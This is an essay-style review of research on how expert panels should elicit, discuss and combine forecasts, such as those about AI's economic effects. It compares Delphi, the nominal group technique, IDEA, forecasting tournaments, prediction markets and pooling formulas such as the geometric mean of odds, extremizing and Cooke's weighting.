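None of these experiments used experts forecasting the effects of AI, so applying them to such a panel involves some guesswork. Panel members may not express confidence on the same scale. *Interpersonal alignment of neural evidence accumulation to social exchange of confidence* notes that the same words or numbers can stand for very different degrees of uncertainty in different people. If fields also differ in how they express confidence, panel members may mistake those differences for differences in knowledge.

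Suppose an engineer and an economist are each right 70% of the time, but the engineer habitually reports 90% confidence where the economist reports 70%. If they disagree, a panel that follows the more confident speaker always sides with the engineer. Confidence-weighted voting gives the engineer's vote a weight of 2.2 and the economist's 0.85, although they should be weighted equally. Rescaling each person's ratings, as Koriat did, would fix this example. But if the engineer really were right 90% of the time, rescaling would remove a difference that the panel should use.

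A panellist's confidence may also come from knowledge of a different question. Someone who builds AI systems may know better than anyone else on the panel what next year's systems will do, and be right to sound sure of it, but may know less than an economist about how quickly hospitals or law firms will reorganise around those systems. The survey by Karger and colleagues suggests that economists and computer scientists disagree most about the second kind of question. Listeners who use the confidence heuristic could easily carry their trust over from the first question to the second, particularly if the speaker answers both in the same tone.

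With ordinary forecasts, outcomes eventually expose people who overstate their confidence. Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017) found in *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* that forecasters who were scored for three years were overconfident by only about 3 percentage points, or 1 point if they had training and worked in teams. A claim about the economy in 2050 can't be checked during a panel's lifetime, so a speaker who overstates their confidence gains the credibility that Price and Stone measured with little risk of the loss that Tenney measured.

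Koriat's result also suggests that if most of the available evidence about an AI question points the wrong way, panellists who have seen more of it will be more confident and more wrong. Deferring to the least confident member would help on such a question but do harm on ordinary ones. An organiser who cannot tell which kind of question the panel faces has no good reason to follow either the most or the least confident member.

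### Asking for confidence in a more useful form

An organiser can ask panellists privately, before they talk, for a range that they are 90% sure contains the answer. Ranges put everyone's confidence on the same scale, and because panellists give them privately, tone and talking time cannot affect how others interpret them. They also record how uncertain panellists were before they could match each other's confidence. But people usually make their ranges too narrow. Moore and Healy cite experiments in which 90% ranges contained the right answer less than half the time.

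Discussion does not necessarily make such ranges worse. Keck and Tang (2018) had people give ranges for general-knowledge questions and financial forecasts, alone and in groups of three. Groups with at least one woman were better calibrated than all-male groups, apparently because their members shared more opinions and information. In the groups that included women, discussion produced ranges at least as good as those from statistically combining members' separate answers. An organiser can therefore collect private ranges first and still let panellists revise them after hearing each other's reasons.

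Calibration questions, whose answers the organiser already knows, show how far to trust each panellist's ranges. If a panellist's 90% ranges contain the truth only half the time, and the errors follow a normal distribution, the ranges would have to be about 2.4 times as wide to contain it 90% of the time. The questions should come from the fields on which the panel will advise, since someone may be well calibrated about chips and badly calibrated about labour markets. Even then, a panellist who is well calibrated about next year may not be well calibrated about 2050.

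Practice might also make confidence more informative. Langer (2022) studied 288 students in groups of 12. At first, the students' ratings of their own competence matched their accuracy so poorly that weighting their estimates by these ratings did worse than plain averaging. After they discussed unrelated estimation problems together, the same weighting did at least as well as a prediction market, in which people bet on the answer. A panel on AI could warm up by discussing questions with known answers. It is unknown whether experts in different fields would learn as much from this as the students did.

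Weighting forecasters by past accuracy avoids relying on their opinions of themselves. Atanasov (2023) cites evidence that forecasters' skill may matter more than how their answers are combined. Weighting by accuracy requires a record of resolved forecasts, which many specialists don't have, and nobody has one for AI's effects over 25 years. A short-range record could still show that a panellist is habitually overconfident, so it is a better guide to how much to widen that person's ranges than to whether the panel should follow them on the long-range question.

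## Trials comparing meeting formats

Asking panellists for private ranges before they talk is one change to a meeting's format. Since the 1960s, researchers have designed complete procedures that set when people write, when they talk and how their separate answers are combined, and have tested several of these against each other and against ordinary meetings.

### The formats, step by step

In a free meeting, people talk face to face, in any order, and agree on an answer. The members of a nominal group never meet, and a researcher averages their answers.

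The nominal group technique, despite its name, is a kind of meeting. Andrew Van de Ven and André Delbecq developed it in the early 1970s, and it has four steps:

1. Members silently write down their ideas.
2. They take turns reading out one idea at a time, and someone lists them all.
3. The group discusses the list.
4. Members vote on the ideas, or rank them, in private.

When the answer is a number, organisers often use a shorter version called estimate-talk-estimate. Members estimate alone, discuss, and then estimate alone again, and the organiser averages the final estimates. Graefe and Armstrong (2010), in *Comparing face-to-face meetings, nominal groups, Delphi and prediction markets*, call groups that follow this procedure "nominal groups", so readers of these studies have to check whether the members of a nominal group met.

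Delphi participants usually answer questions without meeting. A coordinator sends everyone the same questions, collects their anonymous answers and sends back a summary, which may contain only a median or may include everyone's reasons. Participants then revise their answers. After two or more rounds, the coordinator takes the mean or median of the last answers.

The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) is a modern form of estimate-talk-estimate that borrows Delphi's anonymous estimates. *Predicting reliability through structured expert elicitation* (Fraser, Bush and colleagues, 2023) describes groups of four to seven people who first study the question alone and each give a private estimate with reasons. They then see everyone's estimates and reasons without names, and discuss them with a facilitator. Each person makes a second private estimate, and a formula combines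 these. People give a lower bound, an upper bound and then a best estimate, which should make them think of reasons they might be wrong, although Fraser and colleagues acknowledge some evidence against asking in this order.

Researchers have begun to use these formats for questions about AI, including in a 2026 Delphi study of AI risks. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) applies IDEA to the parameters of a risk model. Experts estimate each parameter for several levels of AI capability, explain their estimates in writing, and receive a summary of the discussion before revising them.

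### What each format can prevent

The table shows which of four familiar failures each format should prevent, judging from its steps. Early anchoring means staying too close to the first answer a person hears.

| Format | Early anchoring | Dominance | Pressure to agree | Unshared facts left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free meeting | No | No | No | Partly |
| Averaging without a meeting | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
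| Nominal group technique | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Delphi, numbers only | Yes | Yes | Partly | No |
| Delphi, written reasons | Yes | Mostly | Partly | Partly |
| Estimate-talk-estimate, including IDEA | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly |

In the formats with several rounds, the "yes" for anchoring applies only to first estimates, because people who see a median before revising may well anchor on it.

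Taking turns gives every member a chance to mention an unshared fact before anyone argues. The private vote at the end lets people dissent without having to defend themselves, but they have already heard the discussion. *The Acute Susceptibility of Nominal Grouping to Negativity* (Burton, 1987) reports that even slight negativity can significantly influence the final vote. In Delphi, nobody can interrupt, but members can see what most of the others think. *Methods to Elicit Forecasts from Groups* (Green, Armstrong and Graefe, 2007) warns that this can still lead to conformity.

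No format removes a shared bias unless somebody contributes a fact or argument that exposes it. In a numbers-only Delphi, the four invented experts on office work would each answer 67% and learn that the median was 67%. They would have no reason to revise, and would end up agreeing on a figure far above the 15% that their pooled facts support. If the coordinator also circulated their reasons, each expert would learn three new facts.

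### Early trials of Delphi and its rivals

The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed Delphi and began a series of experiments on it in 1968. Students at the University of California, Los Angeles, in 14 groups of 11 to 30, gave about 13,000 answers to some 350 almanac questions. Face-to-face discussion made the groups' estimates less accurate more often than not, while anonymous feedback usually made them more accurate. Later researchers considered these experiments poorly controlled.

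David Gustafson and colleagues got a different result in 1973. Their participants estimated how likely it was that a person of a given height or weight was a man or a woman. Estimate-talk-estimate was more accurate than both free meetings and Delphi. In the Delphi groups, second estimates were no better than the first and sometimes worse. But this Delphi was unusual because participants sat face to face without talking, so they could see who else was in their group.

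In 1974 Van de Ven and Delbecq asked groups to produce ideas for a job description for student dormitory counsellors. This task suits the nominal group technique, which begins with people writing down ideas, but there is no correct job description, so the trial could not measure accuracy. Participants were most satisfied with the nominal group technique and about equally satisfied with Delphi and free meetings.

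Two later trials on numerical judgments found no difference between estimate-talk-estimate and Delphi. Gregory Fischer's 1981 trial also found estimate-talk-estimate no more accurate than free meetings. In David Boje and Keith Murnighan's 1982 trial, participants considered estimate-talk-estimate more effective and satisfying than Delphi, which they rated only slightly above working alone.

Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed the experiments on Delphi in 1999 and counted how many studies favoured each side.

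| Comparison | Delphi better | Delphi worse | Ties | Chance of a score this good if the formats were equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averages of separate estimates | 12 | 2 | 2 | 0.6% |
| Free meetings | 5 | 1 | 2 | 11% |
| Free meetings, numerical accuracy only | 3 | 1 | 2 | 31% |

The last row is a correction by Graefe and Armstrong, who removed two studies that had not measured the accuracy of numerical judgments. The chances in the last column come from treating each untied study as a coin flip. The evidence that Delphi beats plain averaging is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it beats a meeting, though people often recommend it as a replacement for meetings. These counts give a tiny advantage the same weight as a large one. Rowe and Wright found no consistent evidence that Delphi does better than other structured procedures.

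### Four formats on the same questions

Graefe and Armstrong ran the most direct comparison of meeting formats. They randomly assigned 227 students at the University of Pennsylvania to 44 groups, mostly of four to six people, with 11 groups for each format. The groups answered ten factual questions whose answers were percentages. For example, they estimated the percentage of Americans who were 65 or over in 2000, given that it was 4.1% in 1900.

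Some groups held unstructured meetings, and others used estimate-talk-estimate. In the Delphi groups, members sat at separate computers and saw each other's anonymous estimates, ranges and comments before revising once. The remaining groups traded in a prediction market, buying and selling contracts that paid out according to the true answer. The final price served as the group's estimate. Traders used play money and could not explain their trades to each other.

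The table shows each format's average error in percentage points. The last column shows how much smaller that error was than the error from simply averaging the same members' first estimates. Only six of the 11 market groups gave first estimates, and none of the free-meeting groups did.

| Format | Average error | Improvement on averaged first estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 5.62 | 0.54 |
| Estimate-talk-estimate | 5.92 | 0.41 |
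| Prediction market | 7.07 | 0.17 |
| Free meeting | 7.21 | Unknown |

The overall differences between the four formats were not statistically significant. Delphi was the only format that significantly beat the average of first estimates, and only by half a percentage point. Part of that gain could come from using a median, because Graefe and Armstrong compared the median of the second estimates with the mean of the first, and a wild guess affects a median less than a mean.

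Delphi groups beat the typical member's first estimate by 3.60 points. Averaging the members' first estimates produced 3.06 of those points, so only about 15% of the improvement came from feedback and revision.

The advantage of the structured formats over meetings also depends heavily on one question, about overweight children, on which the meetings were off by 14 points. Without it, Delphi's lead falls from 1.6 points to 0.7, and estimate-talk-estimate's lead falls from 1.3 to 0.5. Delphi had a smaller average error than the meetings on five questions and a larger one on the other five. Before the trial, Graefe and Armstrong asked eight specialists, most of them experienced with prediction markets, to rank the formats, and none expected meetings to beat any other format.

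Students rated estimate-talk-estimate most favorably on seven of eight measures, including cooperation and satisfaction. Delphi participants reported the most disagreement but were the most confident in their group's answers. People in free meetings were the least confident, even though they found the meetings pleasant and cooperative. Traders found their format by far the hardest.

### Why the trials disagree

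These trials measured different outcomes. A format that helps people produce many ideas for a job description may not improve their estimate of a percentage, so counting the trials together as evidence for one format is misleading.

The name "Delphi" also covers procedures that are likely to work differently. People who see only a median can do little more than move their estimates towards it or leave them unchanged, as in the DeGroot model. If they also receive written reasons, they may learn facts and correct mistakes. Rowe and Wright warn that laboratory versions often differ from the original method, partly because their participants are not experts.

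Most trials also used questions on which members had little to tell each other. Graefe and Armstrong deliberately chose questions that did not involve widely scattered information, and their student groups had no hierarchy, so two of the difficulties that structured formats are meant to solve were largely missing. They expect meetings to do worse in real organisations, which is plausible, but their experiment did not test this.

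Almanac questions may also be a poor substitute for forecasts. In another early Delphi experiment, eight groups of about 20 people answered short-range prediction questions. The spread of a group's answers and its members' ratings of their own knowledge were better indicators of the group's accuracy on these questions than on almanac questions.

### Tests of IDEA and repliCATS

Several teams have tested IDEA on questions more like those experts are asked to judge. *Investigate Discuss Estimate Aggregate for structured expert judgement* (Hanea, Wintle and colleagues, 2016) reports that the protocol performed well against both an equally weighted average and a prediction market when participants forecast geopolitical events. The largest body of evidence comes from repliCATS, an Australian-led project in which groups judge whether published findings in the social and behavioural sciences would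 replicate, meaning that a new study would get a statistically significant result in the same direction.

In *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups* (2023), Wintle, Smith and colleagues gave 25 findings to five groups of five people, mostly graduate students and early-career researchers in psychology. For each finding, members read and estimated alone for about 15 minutes, discussed it face to face for about 15 minutes, and then estimated again.

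Of the 625 individual estimates, 254 improved after discussion, 121 got worse and 250 did not change. The participants' average squared error fell by 0.03, from a starting range of about 0.13 to 0.25. These figures measure individual error, which can fall even when a group's average does not improve.

Here, however, the groups' averages must have improved too. A replication either succeeds or fails, so the correct probability is always 0% or 100%, and one member's overestimate cannot offset another's underestimate. The group's average is therefore as far from the truth as its members are on average. The estimates that improved moved 13 percentage points on average, and those that got worse moved 11. Across all 625 estimates, the net movement was about 3 points towards the truth, and the groups' averages moved by the same amount.

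The experiment cannot show how much of this came from discussion, because no comparison group reread the papers and revised alone, and because members saw each other's written reasons before they talked. Participants who considered a wider range of reasons were more accurate, but that may be only because they were more careful.

The combined estimates were on the correct side of 50% for 21 of the 25 findings (84%). Earlier surveys and prediction markets had scored between 61% and 86%, but on different sets of findings, some of which may have been easier. Fraser and colleagues also caution that the replication results were already public, so some participants may have known them. The organisers had removed ten widely reported findings and asked anyone who was sure of an outcome to stay out of the discussion, but someone who half-remembered a result could still have influenced the group.

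Marcoci, Wilkinson and colleagues (2024) ran a harder test that avoided this problem by using findings that nobody had yet replicated. *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints* compared 88 beginners, all undergraduates, with 98 people who had research experience. The team could check the groups' predictions against 29 replications that were large enough, 19 of which succeeded. Another team ran a prediction market and a survey on the same findings.

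| Method | Findings on the correct side of 50% |
|---|---|
| Experienced groups, before discussion | 69% |
| Experienced groups, after discussion | 64% |
| Beginner groups, before discussion | 59% |
| Beginner groups, after discussion | 66% |
| Average of separate survey answers | 72% |
| Final market price | 69% |
| Starting market price, based on p-values | 76% |
| Predicting that every finding will replicate | 66% |

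A simple starting price calculated from the p-value, which measures how surprising the original data would be if there were no real effect, did better than any of the discussing groups. The plain average of estimates from people who never met also did better than those groups. After discussion, neither kind of group beat the rule of always predicting success.

These percentages exaggerate the effect of discussion, because a shift from 51% to 49% changes the prediction. Marcoci and colleagues also measured how close the groups' estimates were to the outcomes. By that measure, the experienced groups became 0.5 percentage points less accurate and the beginners 0.9 points more accurate. With only 29 findings, the differences between methods are also small; the survey got one more right than the market did.

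The same experiment shows that a panel can look well calibrated and still tell its audience very little. After discussion, experienced participants gave the findings an average probability of replicating of 64.8%, almost exactly the share that did. But their estimates for individual findings correlated with the outcomes at only 0.25, which could easily be chance. Giving every finding a 65% chance would match the overall rate just as well without distinguishing the findings that replicated from those that didn't. Beginners' average estimate moved away from the true rate during discussion, from 66.8% to 69.1%.

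repliCATS and a large prediction-market project later judged the same 3,000 papers for SCORE, a programme funded by the American defence research agency DARPA. *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science* compares them on 37 replications. If we pick one finding that replicated and one that did not, each method had a 76% chance of giving the first a higher probability. The market classified 73% of findings correctly and repliCATS 68%, a difference of about two findings.

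Those two figures are medians. The score for repliCATS ranged from 59% to 78%, apparently depending on how the researchers combined the estimates. The *repliCATS-SCORE* dataset contains results from 38 formulas, so the choice of formula could matter more than the choice between a market and a discussion. Picking the best of the 38 after seeing the outcomes would make the method look better than it is, so an organiser has to choose the formula beforehand.

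Weighting experts by their accuracy on test questions is common with IDEA, but *Reconciliation of expert priors for quantities and events* (2023) notes that this often gives all the weight to a single expert. It also notes that IDEA's usual formulas assume independent judgments, which experts can hardly make after talking to each other for 15 minutes. A plain average or median avoids giving one expert all the weight, but it ignores whatever the test questions reveal about skill.

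IDEA also takes a lot of time. A group needs about half an hour for one finding, and a panel estimating a risk model may face dozens of parameters. *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol* suggests that money and practical constraints help explain why conservation organisations still mostly consult experts informally. An organiser could reserve discussion for the estimates members disagree on most, but this would miss cases like that of the four experts, who agree because none has heard the others' facts.

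### What anonymity hides

Anonymity keeps a famous professor's estimate from counting for more than a student's, but it also hides who knows what. In a Delphi on office work, the lawyer could write about the insurers' coming rule on checking AI-generated work. The economist would have reason to believe this if she knew a lawyer wrote it, but she may take an unsigned comment for a rumour. This could easily lead to the kind of discount that left the panel at 38% instead of 15% in the earlier calculation.

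A fully anonymous Delphi also rules out telling everyone who the expert is, even though this helped hidden-profile groups. An economist on the panel cannot direct a question to the right person because she does not know who that is.

A coordinator could label each comment with its author's field but leave out the name, though on a panel with only one lawyer the label would identify the author. Asking for a source for each fact would let colleagues check it, but would not help with confidential facts or with judgment from years of practice. Labels can also mislead. In the COVID-19 test, neither research experience nor statistics quiz scores reliably predicted who would be accurate. But that experience was in judging research in general, and a lawyer's knowledge of insurance rules is much more specific.

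IDEA compromises by keeping the estimates anonymous but letting people talk openly. The lawyer can explain the rule and answer questions about it without having to reveal which estimate is hers. However, a senior or fluent colleague can still sway the discussion. None of these trials changed anonymity while keeping the rest of the format the same, so they can't show whether hiding members' expertise harms a panel of specialists more than revealing their rank does.

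## Forecasting contests and formulas for combining forecasts

Most trials of meeting formats have used almanac questions or published studies, so participants might half-remember an answer. Forecasting contests avoid this problem because the events have not happened yet. They are also good for testing formulas for combining forecasts, since organisers can score every formula against the same outcomes.

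### The Brier score

Contests usually grade forecasters with the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between forecast and outcome for each possible answer. Someone who gives an event a 90% chance also gives a 10% chance that it won't happen. If it happens, the score is (0.9 − 1)² + (0.1 − 0)², or 0.02. If it doesn't, the score is 0.9² + 0.9², or 1.62. A perfect forecast scores 0, the worst possible one scores 2, and a forecast of 50% on a yes-or-no question always scores 0.5. On yes-or-no questions, the Brier score is twice the squared error in the error identity. Some researchers halve the Brier score, so scores from different studies may be on different scales.

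The Brier score rewards honesty. Someone who really believes 70% can expect a score of 0.42 by saying 70% and 0.50 by saying 90%.

### Teams in a geopolitical tournament

In 2011 IARPA, an American intelligence research agency, began a forecasting tournament between five university-based groups. The winning group, the Good Judgment Project, included the psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock and ran experiments on its own forecasters. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) covers the first two years, which included 199 questions, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012. Questions stayed open for 102 days on average, and people could update their forecasts at any time.

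In the first year, the researchers randomly assigned 1,593 people to work alone, to work alone but see the distribution of other people's forecasts, or to join online teams of up to 25. They also gave some people in each condition about 45 minutes of training in probability. The table shows average Brier scores, grouped by when people made their forecasts. All rows except the last cover people who had this training.

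| Arrangement | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1, alone | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| Year 1, alone but seeing others' forecasts | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.23 |
| Year 1, in a team | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| Year 2, alone | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Year 2, in a team | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Year 2, in a superforecaster team | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

Seeing other people's forecasts improved accuracy, and joining a team improved it more. People chose which questions to answer, but the ranking was the same when Mellers and colleagues compared scores within each question. Team members also updated their forecasts slightly more often, which explains only part of their advantage. The researchers had taught them to criticise constructively and explain their forecasts to each other, so the experiment tests teamwork and coaching together.

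The superforecasters were the 60 best performers of the first year, and the researchers put them into five teams of 12. They made 7.8 forecasts per question, compared with 1.6 in ordinary teams. Mellers and colleagues credit much of the superforecasters' success to working together, but no superforecasters worked alone for comparison, so we can't separate the effect of teamwork from the members' skill and effort.

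The table measures individual error, which can fall just because people's forecasts become more alike. *Compromising improves forecasting* (Ferreiro, Deroy and Bahrami, 2023) cites an analysis by Ville Satopää and colleagues that divides the gain from discussion into three parts. About a quarter came from better information, a quarter from less bias, and half from less noise (random scatter in the forecasts). Averaging independent forecasts removes much of that scatter anyway, so perhaps half of the gain could not have come from a formula.

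Teams could also be wrong together. One question asked whether a clash involving government forces would kill a civilian in the South or East China Sea by the end of 2011. In December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death, which counted. Trained teams did worse than untrained people working alone, with scores of 1.44 and 1.31. Constant forecasts of 15% and 19% would have produced roughly those scores. This one result doesn't show that the teams reasoned badly, since events with a 15% chance sometimes happen.

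### Why an online team is not a committee

Members of these teams never had to agree on a forecast. They posted news links, reasons and criticisms on a website, and then each entered their own forecast. They could mention their forecasts to each other, but the site did not systematically display them. The procedure was more like estimate-talk-estimate over several months than like a committee drafting a joint statement.

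The long discussion period probably helped members share facts that their teammates didn't know. A member who forgot to mention something on Monday could post it on Thursday, and teammates could follow the link to check it. In a short meeting, they would have had to take the speaker's word for it. Leader boards showed the best forecasters' scores, which are a better guide to whom to believe than how fluently someone talks.

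Members who commented more were more accurate, with a correlation of about 0.2, although enthusiasm may explain both. The tournament had no consensus-seeking committees to compare with the teams, so it cannot show which of these differences mattered.

Seeking consensus can improve a forecast. In *Democratic Forecast* (Dezecache, Dockendorff and colleagues, 2022), the study mentioned earlier, the average of two small groups' agreed predictions was more accurate than the average of 100 individual ones. Discussion also made the members' own predictions significantly more accurate. Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues point out that nobody recorded what the groups said, so we don't know whether they pooled facts, broke the questions into parts or merely dropped their worst guesses.

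Ferreiro and colleagues looked for a similar effect in the tournament, using 382 yes-or-no questions and 3,067 people in 88 teams. The average of a team's forecasts had a lower error than its members' own forecasts at every stage. The error identity more or less guarantees this, and it also happened when people were shuffled into artificial teams that had never talked. Averaging the teams' averages brought no significant further improvement. This is compatible with Dezecache and colleagues' result, because the tournament teams had not agreed on answers, and some had dozens of members.

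Forecasters who never talk to each other may still lose their independence. In *Modularity and composite diversity affect the collective gathering of information online* (Pescetelli, Rutherford and Rahwan, 2021), volunteers forecast real geopolitical events before and after searching the web, then debated them in groups of about 5 or 25. The more similar two people's profiles were, the more correlated their forecasts became after they had searched separately. Diversity helped the large groups more than the small ones.

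### Markets against polls

A prediction market also combines forecasts without requiring agreement. *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (Atanasov et al., 2017) compared markets with "prediction polls", in which people state probabilities, alone or in teams, and receive Brier scores. The comparison came from the same tournament, and the researchers wrote in Scientific American that they had randomly assigned people to markets or polls.

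Market prices were more accurate than the simple mean of the poll forecasts. But team polls beat the market once the researchers gave less weight to old forecasts, gave more weight to people with good records, and recalibrated the result. The polls' advantage was largest at the start of long questions. Because the winning method combined teamwork with statistical adjustments, its success doesn't show that discussion alone improves forecasts.

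Market prices can also leave out information that traders have. *Are markets more accurate than polls* (Dana, Atanasov and colleagues, 2019) found that combining market prices with people's stated beliefs was more accurate than using the prices alone. Organisers of markets on AI questions should therefore also ask traders for their probabilities.

### One set of forecasts, several answers

Suppose five panellists put the probability of some event at 0.1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 30%. An organiser could take the mean or the median, or use one of three other formulas:

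- The geometric mean of odds converts each forecast to odds, multiplies the five odds together, takes the fifth root and converts the result back to a probability. This is the same as averaging the log-odds.
- Extremizing takes a combined forecast p and replaces it with pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ), where a is greater than 1. This multiplies the log-odds by a and so pushes the forecast away from 50%.
- Cooke's method, named after the mathematician Roger Cooke, is a weighted mean. Panellists first answer test questions, and those who do better get more weight.

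The table shows the results of applying these formulas to the five forecasts, and then to the same forecasts with the lowest changed from one in a thousand to one in a million. The last two rows use invented weights of 60% for one panellist and 10% for each of the others.

| Formula | Lowest forecast 0.1% | Lowest forecast 0.0001% |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 13.0% | 13.0% |
| Median | 10.0% | 10.0% |
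| Geometric mean of odds | 5.4% | 1.4% |
| Mean, extremized with a = 2 | 2.2% | 2.2% |
| Geometric mean of odds, extremized with a = 2 | 0.3% | 0.02% |
| Weighted mean, lowest forecaster tested best | 6.6% | 6.5% |
| Weighted mean, highest forecaster tested best | 21.5% | 21.5% |

In the first column, the largest answer is about 65 times the smallest, although every formula used the same five forecasts. If the most sceptical panellist's forecast changes from one in a thousand to one in a million, the mean barely changes, but the geometric mean of odds falls by almost three quarters. For a question about catastrophe, the choice of formula could affect the estimate more than any discussion among the panellists.

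### What the mean and median assume

Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, work out when each formula gives the correct probability. The mean is correct when exactly one of several accounts applies and nobody knows which. For example, if a question has two equally plausible readings, and the event has a 30% chance under one and an 80% chance under the other, the overall chance is 55%.

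If the 30% and 80% instead come from two people with separate evidence who both started from even odds, their odds should be multiplied, which gives 63%. The geometric mean of their odds gives 57%. All of these answers are above 50%, so a study that only counts how many forecasts fall on the correct side of 50% would score the formulas the same.

Experts on a panel usually have different information about the same situation, so the mean of their forecasts tends to be too cautious. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of fifty years of research, notes that the mean of well-calibrated forecasts may itself be poorly calibrated. In the extreme case of the panel of four invented experts, each knew a separate fact, and the mean gave each fact too little weight.

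The median protects a panel against one absurd answer or a typing error. But it makes no allowance for panelists having separate evidence, and it fails when the outlier knows something the others don't. This failure may be more likely after a discussion. Hanea, Wilkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Mathematically aggregating experts’ predictions of possible futures*, suggest that someone who has heard everyone's arguments and still disagrees may have a good reason.

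### What averaging log-odds assumes

Neyman's *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) argues for the geometric mean of odds on the grounds that it gives weight to experts' low probabilities. An expert who says one in a million is claiming much stronger evidence than one who says one in a thousand, and the geometric mean, which averages log-odds, reflects that difference.

The formula suits panellists who have weighed essentially the same evidence and differ only by random error in how strongly they read it. Like the mean, it gives separate evidence too little weight. It also lets one panellist with an extreme number strongly influence the result. In the second column of the table, the combined answer is 1.4% even though four of the five panellists say 5% or more. If the fifth said zero, the combined answer would be zero, whatever the others said. That is reasonable if the fifth has decisive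 evidence, but it is a serious error if the fifth is overconfident, as people often are when judging very small probabilities.

### When extremizing helps and when it misleads

Extremizing is meant to correct the excessive caution of averages. The right amount depends on how much the panellists' evidence overlaps, which can't be worked out from the forecasts alone, as the example of the four invented experts showed. Suppose three people start from even odds and each arrives at 70%. If their evidence is entirely separate, the correct value of a is 3, which gives a combined forecast of 93%. If two of them read the same report and the third read a different one, it is 2 (84%), and if all three read the same report, it is 1 (70%).

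*Robust forecast aggregation via additional queries* (2025) illustrates how much information forecasts leave out. Its model allows a separate piece of information for each subset of experts who might share it. Five experts form 31 such subsets, so the organiser has five forecasts and up to 31 unknowns.

Extremizing makes forecasts less accurate when a shared bias has misled the panel. Suppose a panel gives many events a 70% chance and the organiser extremizes this to 84%. If 85% of the events happen, the average Brier score improves from 0.30 to 0.26. If only 40% happen because the panel shared a bias, the score worsens from 0.66 to 0.88. For the four invented experts, who share misleading public evidence, extremizing with a = 2 would raise the forecast from 67% to 80%, although their pooled facts support 15%.

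The formula also assumes that the starting point is 50%. Suppose events of a certain kind happen 10% of the time, and two people with separate evidence each say 20%. Both have found reasons to go above the base rate, so together they should say 36%. Extremizing with a = 2 instead gives 6%. According to *Tell Me Why* (2025), Neyman and Roughgarden have shown how far to extremize when the starting point is known and the forecasters' information overlaps in a particular way. Hanea and colleagues object that in practice the base rate is usually unknown. For an event without precedent, panellists may not even agree on what a base rate would mean.

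Asking experts one more question can reveal some of the overlap in what they know. *Tell Me Why* describes a method that asks people for their own forecast and the forecast they expect from others, then uses both to infer which information is shared and which is new. If the four experts each said 67% but expected colleagues with only the public evidence to say 82%, the organiser could infer that each knew a fact that lowered their forecast. Adding the four gaps, in log-odds, to the public forecast of 82% would recover the 15%, provided that the four facts were independent and the experts had guessed correctly what the others knew.

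Other methods use only the pattern of the forecasts. University of York researchers helped create one, the "skew-adjusted extremized mean", which is meant to identify small groups of especially well-informed forecasters (*Forecasting and the wisdom of crowds*). But on a question without feedback, a well-informed minority and a stubborn one can produce the same pattern.

### What Cooke's weighting assumes

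Cooke's method requires test questions similar enough to the real one that skill carries over. When they are, the method can shift weight from people with poor judgment to people with good judgment, which no equal-weight formula can do. But it still takes a mean, so it counts a source twice if the two highest scorers learned everything from it, and it underweights their evidence if each has separate evidence.

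Hanea and colleagues note that the evidence for performance weighting comes from experts estimating measurable quantities, such as a concentration or a cost, rather than the probabilities of single events. Scores for probabilities are much less stable, so an organiser would need many more test questions to tell good forecasters from lucky ones. A panel on AI could therefore use performance weighting with more confidence to estimate next year's spending on computing than to estimate the chance of a catastrophe.

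### Scoring the formulas

Hanea and colleagues tested 21 formulas on up to three datasets: 25 replications of published findings, 155 events that IDEA groups had forecast in the IARPA tournament, and 304 events from the Good Judgment Project. An extremized mean scored best on most measures in every dataset, while the plain mean was consistently among the worst. The median also did poorly, though slightly better than the mean on the Good Judgment data.

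This is weaker evidence for extremizing than it seems, because the researchers chose its strength to fit outcomes they already knew. On the replication data they chose a strong version, which turns 60% into about 77%. The plain mean was also on the correct side of 50% more than 84% of the time, so moving it further from 50% would usually help. Hanea and colleagues warn that extremizing would do badly on questions where the average is often on the wrong side. The differences between formulas were also small. On the IDEA forecasts, all the formulas had average Brier scores between 0.09 and 0.10 on the researchers' scale.

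They also tried weighting people by substitutes for a track record, including quiz scores, the length of their comments and the number of reasons they gave. Weights based on how narrow people's ranges were did reasonably well. The rest did not clearly justify the extra work, although most of them could be tested only on the 25 replications.

The geometric mean of odds has a mixed record. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) cites studies in which this method performed very well on real forecasts, but it was mediocre on most measures in the replication data. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) tested the method on repeated forecasts by an AI system and found that it did not consistently beat the plain mean.

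The same paper identifies one practical advantage of averaging log-odds. When a run of the system failed, the researchers recorded a forecast of 50%. If four runs produce forecasts of 95% and one fails, the mean falls 9 percentage points below 95%, but the geometric mean of odds falls only about 4. Averaging log-odds limits the damage from an uninformative answer near 50%, although it magnifies the damage from a careless answer near zero. An organiser could choose between the formulas by asking which mistake the panel is more likely to make.

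### Months of feedback

All the successful methods in the tournament depended on outcomes arriving quickly. Organisers used those outcomes to identify superforecasters, weight people by their records and decide how strongly to extremize the combined forecasts. Forecasters saw their own scores and those of their leading rivals, and they had many chances to learn from their mistakes. Even so, when they said they were 100% sure early in a question's forecasting period, they were right only about 70% of the time.

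A panel estimating AI's effects in 2050 has no outcomes against which to test formulas for combining its forecasts. It could use an exponent fitted to geopolitical forecasts, but this assumes that its members' evidence overlaps as much as the geopolitical forecasters' did, and that its members are on the wrong side of 50% as rarely. It would be more cautious to publish the individual forecasts along with the results of several formulas, so that readers can see how much the combined estimate depends on the formula.

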